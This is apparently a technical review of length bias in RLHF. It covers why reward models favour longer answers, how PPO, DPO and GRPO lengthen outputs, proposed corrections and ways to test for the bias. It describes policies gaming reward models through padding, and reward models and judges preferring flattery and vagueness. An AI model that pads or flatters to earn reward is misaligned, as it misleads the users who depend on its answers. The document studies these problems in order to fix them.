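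WebGPT fits this explanation well. Its reward model was 61.5% accurate on held-out pairs, only about six points better than the longer-answer rule, and its correlation with length was the highest of the three. RLCD fits less well, because its reward model reached 80% accuracy and still had a correlation of 0.67 with length.

PPO then turns the correlation between length and reward into longer text, because adding sentences reliably raises the reward and is easier than being right more often.

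Singhal and colleagues looked for the origin of the bias in individual training pairs. They trained each reward model for five passes over the data and defined its confidence in a pair as the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, averaged from the second pass on. Confidence was near zero for most pairs, which means that the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. In the remaining pairs, the model usually gave the longer answer the higher reward, whether or not that answer was the preferred one. They concluded that a small set of "easy" examples, in which the longer answer is preferred, may have a disproportionate effect on training.

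This pattern doesn't show that these examples cause the bias. A reward model that already scores by length, for whatever reason, will be most confident about pairs with a large difference in length. If the easy examples caused the bias, removing them should reduce it. Singhal and colleagues tested this by training new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, where the pattern had been clearest.

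Their best evidence that the reward is to blame, and not PPO, comes from a small experiment in the appendix. They trained a reward model on judgements of which answer was less harmful. Its correlation with length was about −0.3, presumably because a refusal is short and safe, and PPO with this reward did not make answers longer. The algorithm was the same, so the growth in the main experiments must depend on what the reward model had learned. (DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets.)

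A larger reward model might rely less on length because it can learn more about content. When Singhal and colleagues moved from 7 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy improved only slightly, but this small increase in size gives little evidence about the much larger reward models that developers can train now.

### Changing the data or the reinforcement learning

The most direct remedy is to balance the data. For every range of length difference, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred half the time. They also tried adding mismatched pairs, in which a question's own rejected answer counts as better than the preferred answer to a different question. These pairs train the reward model to score whether an answer fits its prompt, which can't be judged from length. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and its correlation with length.

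| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models tend to learn easy features even from balanced data, but they didn't isolate the reason.

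The balanced RLCD model still agreed with 73.1% of the labels, ten points more than the rule of always picking the longer answer, so it must have learned something besides length. Balancing stops length from predicting the label in the training pairs, but it doesn't remove features that tend to accompany length when a model writes freely. In RLCD the losing reply often comes from a model instructed to be unhelpful, so signs of effort, such as detail or a follow-up question, probably mark the winner. A reward model that favors those signs will give higher scores to longer answers even if it hasn't learned to use length itself.

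Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that reduced the correlation everywhere without reducing accuracy, even though it wasn't aimed at length. It needs no new labels and added only 25% to the data, so it is worth trying first.

The next table shows how the same changes to the data, and four changes to the reinforcement learning step, affect the policy. Each cell gives the mean length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. A dash means there is no usable result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

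| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| SFT model, no PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Data balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
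| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out of training | 127, 48% | – | – |

No remedy worked on all three datasets. Balancing worked very well on Stack, where answers became shorter than the SFT model's and still beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, adding mismatched pairs cut the length by 40% without measurably lowering the win rate. So did reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from the reward and divides by its standard deviation. On RLCD, every change that shortened the answers also lowered the win rate, though the judges' length bias may explain some of that drop.

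A lower correlation also doesn't guarantee shorter answers. On RLCD, the mismatched pairs lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens instead of 94.

Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 nearly halved answer length on WebGPT but had little effect on Stack and none on RLCD. It lowered the win rate by at least five points on all three datasets.

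Removing the KL penalty can make outputs much longer. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two models to summarize Reddit posts. The summaries had an average length of 51 with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and 220 without the penalty. GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

A length penalty charges for length openly. Singhal and colleagues changed the reward to

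$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the recent standard deviation of the reward and $N$ is roughly the SFT model's average length. With $N = 100$, a 200-token answer loses one standard deviation. On two of the three datasets, training under this penalty failed to raise the reward at all. That is informative in itself. If most of what the reward model can recognize is length, then taking length away leaves the policy with very little to learn from.

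### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Other researchers have tried to keep length out of the reward by letting one component of the reward model absorb the length bias during training and then discarding that component.

Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together, using a method called product of experts. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million and a higher learning rate, and its input contained random noise that obscured most of the meaning but left the length detectable. Training fitted the two models' combined score to the human choices, so when the small model already predicted a choice from length, training pushed the large one less to learn the same thing. They then used only the large model for PPO.

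For a policy that started from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of Llama, ordinary PPO raised the average answer length from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since the limit was 512 tokens). With the new reward model, the average rose only to 586, less than half the increase. Human annotators preferred the new method's answers to those of ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 57.5% when ties count as half. Shen and colleagues say that they used only a limited number of samples for this comparison and that the method reduces length bias without eliminating it.

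This design doesn't limit the small model to learning length. It learns whatever features a weak model can detect in garbled text, which may include some useful features as well as other superficial ones that developers would like to remove.

A reward model's correlation with length is a poor guide to how much its policy's answers will grow, because the correlation pools answers to many different prompts and the starting models differ. The reward model based on Alpaca had a correlation of only 0.18, but its policy's answers grew by 34%. One based on BLOOMZ had a correlation of 0.39, and its policy's answers grew by 2%.

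Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used a single reward model with two outputs, or "heads". One head gives a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. The sum of the two has to predict the human choices under the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss acts on the correlation $\rho$ between each score and the length of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}^{L} = \left|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\right| - \rho(r^L, \text{length})$$

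One loss pushes the correlation between reward and answer length towards 1 for the reward model's length head and towards 0 for its quality head. Another loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they use different information from the network. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

On the OpenAssistant data, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's score against average length. At average lengths of about 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with the quality head scored higher than the best trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs had length penalties, reward clipping and more tuning. Eight college students compared policies of similar average length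 and also preferred those trained with the quality head. Their guidelines asked them to value brevity, which might have mattered more if the lengths had differed.

One published example is a request to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The policy trained with the quality head corrected the sum in 18 tokens. A policy trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty used 69 tokens, including a statement that it was glad to have helped.

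Zhao and colleagues object to this approach because a correlation coefficient captures only a linear relation. They trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, which let them capture nonlinear relations too. The reward rose steeply and almost linearly for answers shorter than about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly for longer ones.

With a bias of this shape, a constant penalty per token can correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 to the reward for each token up to 100 and nothing after that, and a developer subtracts 0.005 for every token. Padding an answer from 50 to 100 tokens still earns a net 0.25, so the model still has an incentive to pad short answers. A 300-token answer loses a full point more than a 100-token one, even though the bias added nothing for the extra 200 tokens.

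Zhao and colleagues therefore train the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. They alternate between training the reward model and the network that fits the curve, eight steps each, so that the curve tracks the bias as it changes.

The table below shows how well each kind of reward model agrees with people when they preferred the longer answer and when they preferred the shorter one. The Vicuna results are from Chen and colleagues, and the others are from Zhao and colleagues. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the other two, using the share of pairs in which people chose the longer answer (66% for Vicuna and 58% for the rest).

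| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, standard | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| Vicuna-7B, two heads | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two heads | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
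| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| Gemma2-9B, two heads | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

The two-headed Vicuna model still picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, more often than people do, even though its scores have almost no correlation with length. This is probably because Chen and colleagues computed the correlation over answers to many prompts at once. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so the model can remove the overall correlation by lowering all its scores on prompts that usually get long answers. It can still score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher, and a policy learns from that comparison. Pooling can't fully explain the result, because the fitted-curve method also pools prompts and brings the share of longer answers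 picked down to about the human level.

The fitted curve also performed best in practice. When the Qwen reward model chose the best of eight answers, the curve reduced the average length of the chosen answers from 148 tokens to 125 and raised the length-controlled win rate over the SFT model from 68.3% to 72.6%. The two-headed model chose slightly shorter answers, averaging 115 tokens, and reached 71.4%. When the reward models relabeled preference pairs for DPO, the curve reduced the length of the resulting policy's answers from 254 tokens to 174. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, using their own versions of the competing methods. They left out PPO because of its cost, so we don't know how well the fitted curve works when a policy is trained directly against the reward model and can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

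Zhao and colleagues also question whether the reward should be entirely independent of length. Their Gemma model picks the longer answer 54% of the time, compared with 58% for people, so the correction for length may already be slightly too strong.

### Padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested what people think of length by itself, using pairs of answers that differed as little as possible in other ways. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it longer while changing nothing else, then rewrite the result to make it shorter again. They paired these two rewrites so that any traces left by rewriting should be similar in both. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people voted on each pair.

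Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same widely used preference dataset, chose the longer version in the length pairs 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time.

People choose the longer answer in well over half of ordinary preference pairs, but here they rejected it two times out of three. Both findings make sense if people like the content that longer answers usually add and dislike length without it. A reward model trained on ordinary pairs gets many examples of people preferring longer answers, but few of people rejecting length that adds no content.

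The rewrites can change style as well as length. In the published example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became longer and much stiffer, with "muscular fortification" in place of stronger muscles. Some votes against the long versions may have been due to their style rather than their length.

The other features gave mixed results:

- **Lists.** The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists almost as much. This preference is strong, but it is mostly not an error.
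- **Jargon.** The reward models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. The models were close to indifferent to something that people disliked.
- **Vagueness.** The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The voters here were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expertise.
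- **Flattery.** The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. General-purpose models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs across all five features. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the voters often disagreed among themselves, most of all about length.

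Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same biases in 2,500 answer pairs from the training data. Annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. They barely preferred jargon, so the data may have lacked the evidence the reward models needed to learn that people dislike it when the rest of the answer stays the same.

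To correct this, they fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which only the rejected answer showed the feature, using 500 to 1,000 pairs for each feature. They made these by taking pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and having GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

The correction reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, with a confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The models chose the longer version 15.2 points less often, so they had learned to favor long answers less in general, without clearly learning which long answers people reject. For lists and flattery, where there had been little excess to correct, disagreement rose by about four points, which is also within the margin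 of error. It therefore makes sense to compare a bias with human votes before training against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, so the effect on a policy's answers is still unknown.

### Testing a reward model for length bias

The tests below are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The early ones need only the preference data and the reward model, and can prevent a wasted training run.

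1. **Score the longer-answer rule on the preference data**, separately for each kind of prompt, and compare it with the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. If the two are close, as on WebGPT, the reward model has learned little about content. Better labels will then help more than any correction for length.

2. **Split the held-out accuracy by which answer people preferred**, the longer or the shorter, and work out how often the reward model picks the longer one. Compare this with how often people do. A reward model that picks the longer answer 78% of the time when people do so 66% of the time is exaggerating their preference. If the shares match, the reward model may still be copying a preference for length that the labeling guide encouraged.

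3. **Sample eight answers per prompt from the SFT model** and correlate reward with length within each prompt, then average over prompts. Pooling all the answers can hide the bias. Plot the average reward for each range of lengths as well. If the curve is steep and then flat, a constant charge per token will leave the incentive to pad short answers in place.

4. **See which of the eight answers the reward model ranks first.** If its choices are much longer than the average of the eight, PPO will probably lengthen answers too, and it can go further because it isn't restricted to what the SFT model already writes. This test reuses the samples from the previous one.

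5. **Make padded and unpadded versions of the same answers and have people vote on them.** A hundred pairs give a margin of error of about ten points, enough to detect a gap like the one between 60% and 34%. Include some pairs in which the shorter version leaves out something the user needs. Otherwise a reward model that always picks the shorter answer would look perfect. The same procedure works for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

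6. **Do a short PPO run and a second one with the length-only reward.** Set the target length so that both policies write answers of about the same length, and compute the non-length reward gain for the first. Then have people or a tested judge compare the two policies directly. If the policy trained on the learned reward doesn't win, the reward model has added nothing detectable beyond length, and the next step is to go back to the preference data.

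## Length added by the training objective

Answers can get longer during training even when the reward doesn't depend on length. The cause is the training objective, the formula that turns preferences or rewards into updates. DPO sums a score over all the tokens in an answer, while GRPO and much PPO code divide by the number of tokens. Both approaches make updates affect long and short answers differently.

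The effect is easiest to isolate in RLVR, where the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Chains of thought often get steadily longer during this training, and length bias in people or reward models can't explain the growth. Only some of the extra text helps the model solve more problems.

### How DPO's reward grows with length

The implicit reward in DPO compares the tuned model's probability for an answer with the starting model's. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

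$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If tuning makes every token about 2% more probable, the average log-ratio is 0.02, which sums to 2 over a 100-token answer and 6 over a 300-token answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning, even though tuning raised the probability of each token by the same proportion in both answers.

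If the preferred answer is the longer one, training can reduce the loss by making all the text slightly more probable, without learning what made the answer better. If it is the shorter one, making all the text slightly less probable has the same effect. For example, at an average log-ratio of −0.02 per token, a 100-token answer scores −2 and a 300-token answer scores −6.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested how much this matters. From UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, they took 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter. They ran DPO on each subset, starting from the SFT version of Tulu 2 13B. Across five benchmarks, the model trained on longer preferred answers averaged 51.0% accuracy, and the one trained on shorter preferred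 answers averaged 40.6%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the second model scored 6.0%, down from 37.2% before DPO.

A model that had learned to make all text less probable could well fail like this. When Lu and colleagues corrected the objective so that both answers contributed the same number of tokens, the model trained on shorter winners scored 49.7%. The experiment shows that DPO is sensitive to length, but they measured accuracy, not how long the answers became.

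DPO weights each preference pair by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, so the weight falls as the gap grows. A gap of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.40, and a gap of −0.4 gives 0.60. The argument that DPO lengthens answers because pairs with longer winners get inflated rewards, and so contribute more to the update, is therefore incomplete. Longer answers do add more token terms to the update, which increases their contribution, but the argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

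In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the lengthening by running DPO on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with two datasets in which people only slightly favored longer answers. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The tuned models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ made the answers even longer.

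To find the cause, Park and colleagues checked how well length predicts the implicit reward. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward among answers from the dataset, but 30% to 46% among answers the tuned models had written. They concluded that the implicit reward goes wrong on text unlike its training data, as an ordinary reward model does.

Some of that correlation arises simply because the log-ratios are summed over tokens. When a model writes an answer, its average log-ratio against the starting model at each position is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The total therefore tends to rise with every extra token, even if tuning gave the model no preference for length. This makes the 30% to 46% weaker evidence of a learned bias than it looks.

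DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. When Lu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average answer length went from 421 to 422 tokens. They suggest that the model's earlier training, which already included RLHF and DPO, had made its answer length stable.

### Corrections to DPO

Park and colleagues add a length term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

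This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of $\alpha$ per token in the RLHF objective. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a winner that is 200 tokens longer than the loser adds 2 to the term in brackets. At the start of training, when the implicit rewards are equal, that pair gets a weight of 0.12 in the update, compared with 0.88 for a pair whose winner is 200 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns much more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

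In their experiments, the length term brought answer lengths close to those of the SFT model without significantly changing the win rate. They also compared two models with similar average lengths, one kept short by a high $\beta$ and the other by the length term. The model with the length term had a win rate close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. This suggests that a stronger KL constraint is an inefficient way to shorten answers, because it also blocks useful changes.

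Lu and colleagues' correction, SamPO, draws the same number of tokens at random from each answer and sums the log-ratios over only those tokens. In the example above, it would use 100 of the long answer's 300 tokens, so both sums would be about 2.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the reward more radically by dropping the starting model and using the average log-probability per token, $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$. They also require the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a set margin. Taking the average is essential because a sum puts longer answers at a disadvantage. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, the sum is −50 for a 100-token answer and −150 for a 300-token one. For the long answer to win on the sum, the probability of its average token would have to rise from about 61% to 85%.

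When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO, the length-controlled win rate of a model based on Mistral 7B fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. This result doesn't measure the problem in DPO, because DPO subtracts the starting model's log-probability, which already cancels most of the difference between long and short answers. Meng and colleagues found that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

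Lu and colleagues tested all of these methods under similar conditions. Each cell below gives the average number of tokens and a win rate. The win rate is the length-controlled AlpacaEval score for Tulu and Llama, and the raw win rate against the SFT model, judged by GPT-4, for Pythia.

| Method | Tulu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Pythia 2.8B, dialogues | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
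| Before tuning | 262, 10% | 421, 23% | – | – |
| DPO | 372, 15% | 422, 23% | 250, 74% | 54, 61% |
| Length term | 250, 13% | 377, 27% | 246, 69% | 47, 58% |
| SimPO | 336, 8% | 375, 31% | 15, 79% | 32, 33% |
| SamPO | 339, 18% | 375, 32% | 113, 83% | 70, 66% |

SamPO had the best win rate in every column, but its developers ran the comparison, and its summaries were longer than DPO's. The length term barely shortened the dialogue answers in this comparison, although Park and colleagues found a large effect with the same base model and data. The value of $\alpha$ may explain the difference, so anyone using the term should tune $\alpha$ and measure the result.

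SimPO made answers too short on the dialogues. Where the preferred reply in the data offered to give the user some links, the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so a high win rate doesn't rule out answers that are too short.

We also can't tell from the Tulu results how much of the growth came from summing over tokens. SamPO removed only 30% of the increase from 262 to 372. A variant that averages the log-ratios and then rescales them removed about 80%, but had a slightly lower win rate than DPO. Both are supposed to remove the same dependence on length. The rest of the growth may come from the preference data, or the corrections may have effects of their own. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another correction of this kind and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter.

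### How GRPO spreads a penalty over tokens

GRPO's score for an answer relative to its group is the advantage, $A_i$. With $G$ answers in the group, and leaving out the limit on the size of each update, the quantity GRPO maximizes is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Every token in an answer therefore has a weight proportional to $A_i/|o_i|$. With an advantage of −1, each token of a wrong 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.01. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a penalty of 0.001.

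This can lengthen answers. For example, a model might reach a point where it could either give its (wrong) result or write "Wait" and start checking. Stopping gives a 100-token answer, while continuing gives a 1,000-token answer that is still wrong. The update makes both choices less likely, but it acts ten times as strongly against stopping, so probability shifts towards continuing.

The effect is reversed for correct answers, so short ones get the strongest reinforcement. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the total penalty on wrong answers equals the total reward for right ones. GRPO's formula therefore implies that wrong answers should get longer and right ones shorter than in training without the division, but not that answers get longer on average.

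In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without it. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, and does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on competition maths problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and using no KL penalty.

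Under both versions, answers got longer as the reward rose, but under ordinary GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented that later growth. Its wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also substantially shorter, and overall accuracy held up. Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra mathematical pretraining.

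These experiments changed two things at once, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the length division. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong, and this weighting could also affect length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds independent evidence that incorrect answers contribute to the added length. It compared two versions of a simpler training method. The version trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than the version trained only on correct ones, as the analysis predicts.

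The same fault can affect PPO. Its formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. A team that sees unexplained growth in answer length may therefore need to check whether its own code divides by length, even if the documented formula doesn't.

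Removing the division doesn't necessarily change what the model learns. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones and found the same performance trends with and without Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO. The correction is now standard advice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends it specifically to keep length from diluting the penalty for wrong answers.

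### DAPO's changes

*DAPO* (2025) kept the standard deviation but changed the averaging. It adds up the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens, so every token has the same weight before the advantage is applied. GRPO, by contrast, gives each token in a 100-token answer ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer from the same group.

Length then no longer dilutes the penalty for a wrong answer. But a long correct answer also gets more total reinforcement than a short correct one, because more tokens carry the full weight. The group's total length is still in the denominator, so each token gets less weight when the answers to a question are long. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

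DAPO also uses "overlong reward shaping", which adds a penalty to the reward for answers that run too long. Its purpose differs from that of the token-level loss, which changes only how the reward acts on the tokens. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long reasoning, adopts DAPO's token-level loss but doesn't list overlong reward shaping among the parts it adopts.

### PPO on problems the model can't solve

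*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that PPO lengthens answers when most rewards are negative and shortens them when most are positive. The argument starts from how PPO assigns a final reward to the tokens that led up to it. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward from each point in the answer. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how far back a difference between the predicted and actual reward at the end affects earlier tokens.

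For $\lambda$ below 1, they show that the average loss is approximately proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $R$ is the final reward minus the value network's prediction just before the end. If $R = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer answers when the answers are wrong. When $R$ is positive, the loss is lowest for short answers.

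The $T$ in this formula comes from averaging the loss over tokens, a step that Liu and colleagues found in code but not in PPO's definition. If the code summed the token losses or divided by a constant, the $T$ would disappear from this leading term. So the result describes PPO as people commonly run it.

The formula also assumes that $R$ has the same sign as the reward. If the value network correctly predicted the reward of −0.5, $R$ would be close to zero and the pressure toward longer answers would disappear. PPO should therefore lengthen answers only while its value network underestimates how often the model fails.

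Fatemi and colleagues tested their claim on four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 could not solve even after many attempts. Every answer got the same reward of −0.5, but answers still grew longer during PPO training, and the loss fell as they did. This is good evidence that length can increase without any gain in accuracy, although the test covered only one model and four problems.

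The paper treats the falling loss as direct evidence that minimizing the loss caused the growth. But with a constant reward, its formula makes the loss fall whenever answers get longer, whatever the cause. The effect on the token that ends the answer is a more convincing mechanism. When an answer fails, the update makes its tokens less likely, including the final one, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final token receives the full penalty, and a token 100 places earlier receives less than 1% of it. PPO should therefore discourage stopping much more strongly than it discourages the earlier reasoning.

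GRPO instead shortened answers on problems of this kind. If every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty remains in the objective. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems, its answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. They think this is because short answers incur a smaller KL penalty. If the model were simply reasoning longer because the problems were difficult, it would be hard to explain why the two algorithms changed length in opposite directions on problems it could not solve.

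On problems that the model could sometimes solve, answers got shorter and more accurate under both algorithms. Fatemi and colleagues found this on each of three sets of four competition problems, with average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5% before training.

They used this result to shorten the answers of already-trained reasoning models, running PPO on only eight problems with no length penalty. Average length fell by 54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 40% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They report a slight rise in average accuracy, but this came from large gains on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on all three maths benchmarks for both models. They also chose checkpoints that gave short answers with reasonable accuracy, so a new user might not get quite the same trade-off.

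### Testing whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning can raise accuracy. A model might find a mistake by checking its work, get the reward, and become more likely to check next time. Fatemi and colleagues accept that this happens, but think the objective usually makes answers longer first, and training then reinforces the extra text when it happens to lead to a correct answer. Either process could produce the common pattern of length and accuracy rising together.

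The best test is to train twice from the same checkpoint, with the same data and reward, and change only how the loss treats length. If the length-neutral run reaches the same accuracy with shorter answers, the objective caused the extra length. If its answers also grow, and stopping that growth lowers accuracy, the longer reasoning is probably useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, answers still grew early in training after the correction, but most of the later growth disappeared, which suggests that both the objective and useful reasoning had made answers longer.

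With only the finished model, one can test whether the added length helps by cutting the reasoning off at several points and asking for an immediate answer. Suppose training raised the average chain of thought from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the model gets 74% of problems right when cut off at 2,000 tokens and 75% with its full reasoning, the extra 3,000 tokens add very little. If it gets only 60% at the cutoff, the extra tokens matter for this model. But a model trained to reason slowly may be only halfway through a solution at 2,000 tokens, so only another training run could show whether solving the problems required 5,000.

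Fatemi and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correct answers on one maths benchmark averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519. Hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so this difference doesn't show that shortening an answer makes it more likely to be right. Testing that requires comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same problem.

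Counting phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues found these phrases in base models before any reinforcement learning. The phrases became more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate.

### How length penalties work

Even with the bias removed, the objective does not penalize length, so developers who want shorter reasoning often add a length penalty to the reward. The simplest is a fixed penalty per token, but it can discourage long reasoning on problems that need it.

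*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several ways to avoid this. Some penalties are more lenient towards long answers, so that the model can still work through hard questions. Others set a token budget based on the question's difficulty and penalize only answers that exceed it. One method, AutoThink, lowers the reward for correct answers as they get longer and raises it for incorrect ones, on the theory that a failed attempt should at least be thorough.

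*EFRame* (2025) points out that length penalties interact badly with GRPO's standardization. If two wrong answers have 500 and 1,500 tokens and the penalty is 0.00001 per token, their rewards are −0.005 and −0.015. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the first answer had been right and the second wrong. The tiny penalty becomes the entire training signal, and the model learns to give short wrong answers.

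One remedy is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same reward and the update is zero. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) uses such a reward, which falls with length among correct answers but never goes below a set minimum. It also trains on reasoning that has been cut short and then completed with an answer, so the model learns to stop once it has reasoned enough to answer.

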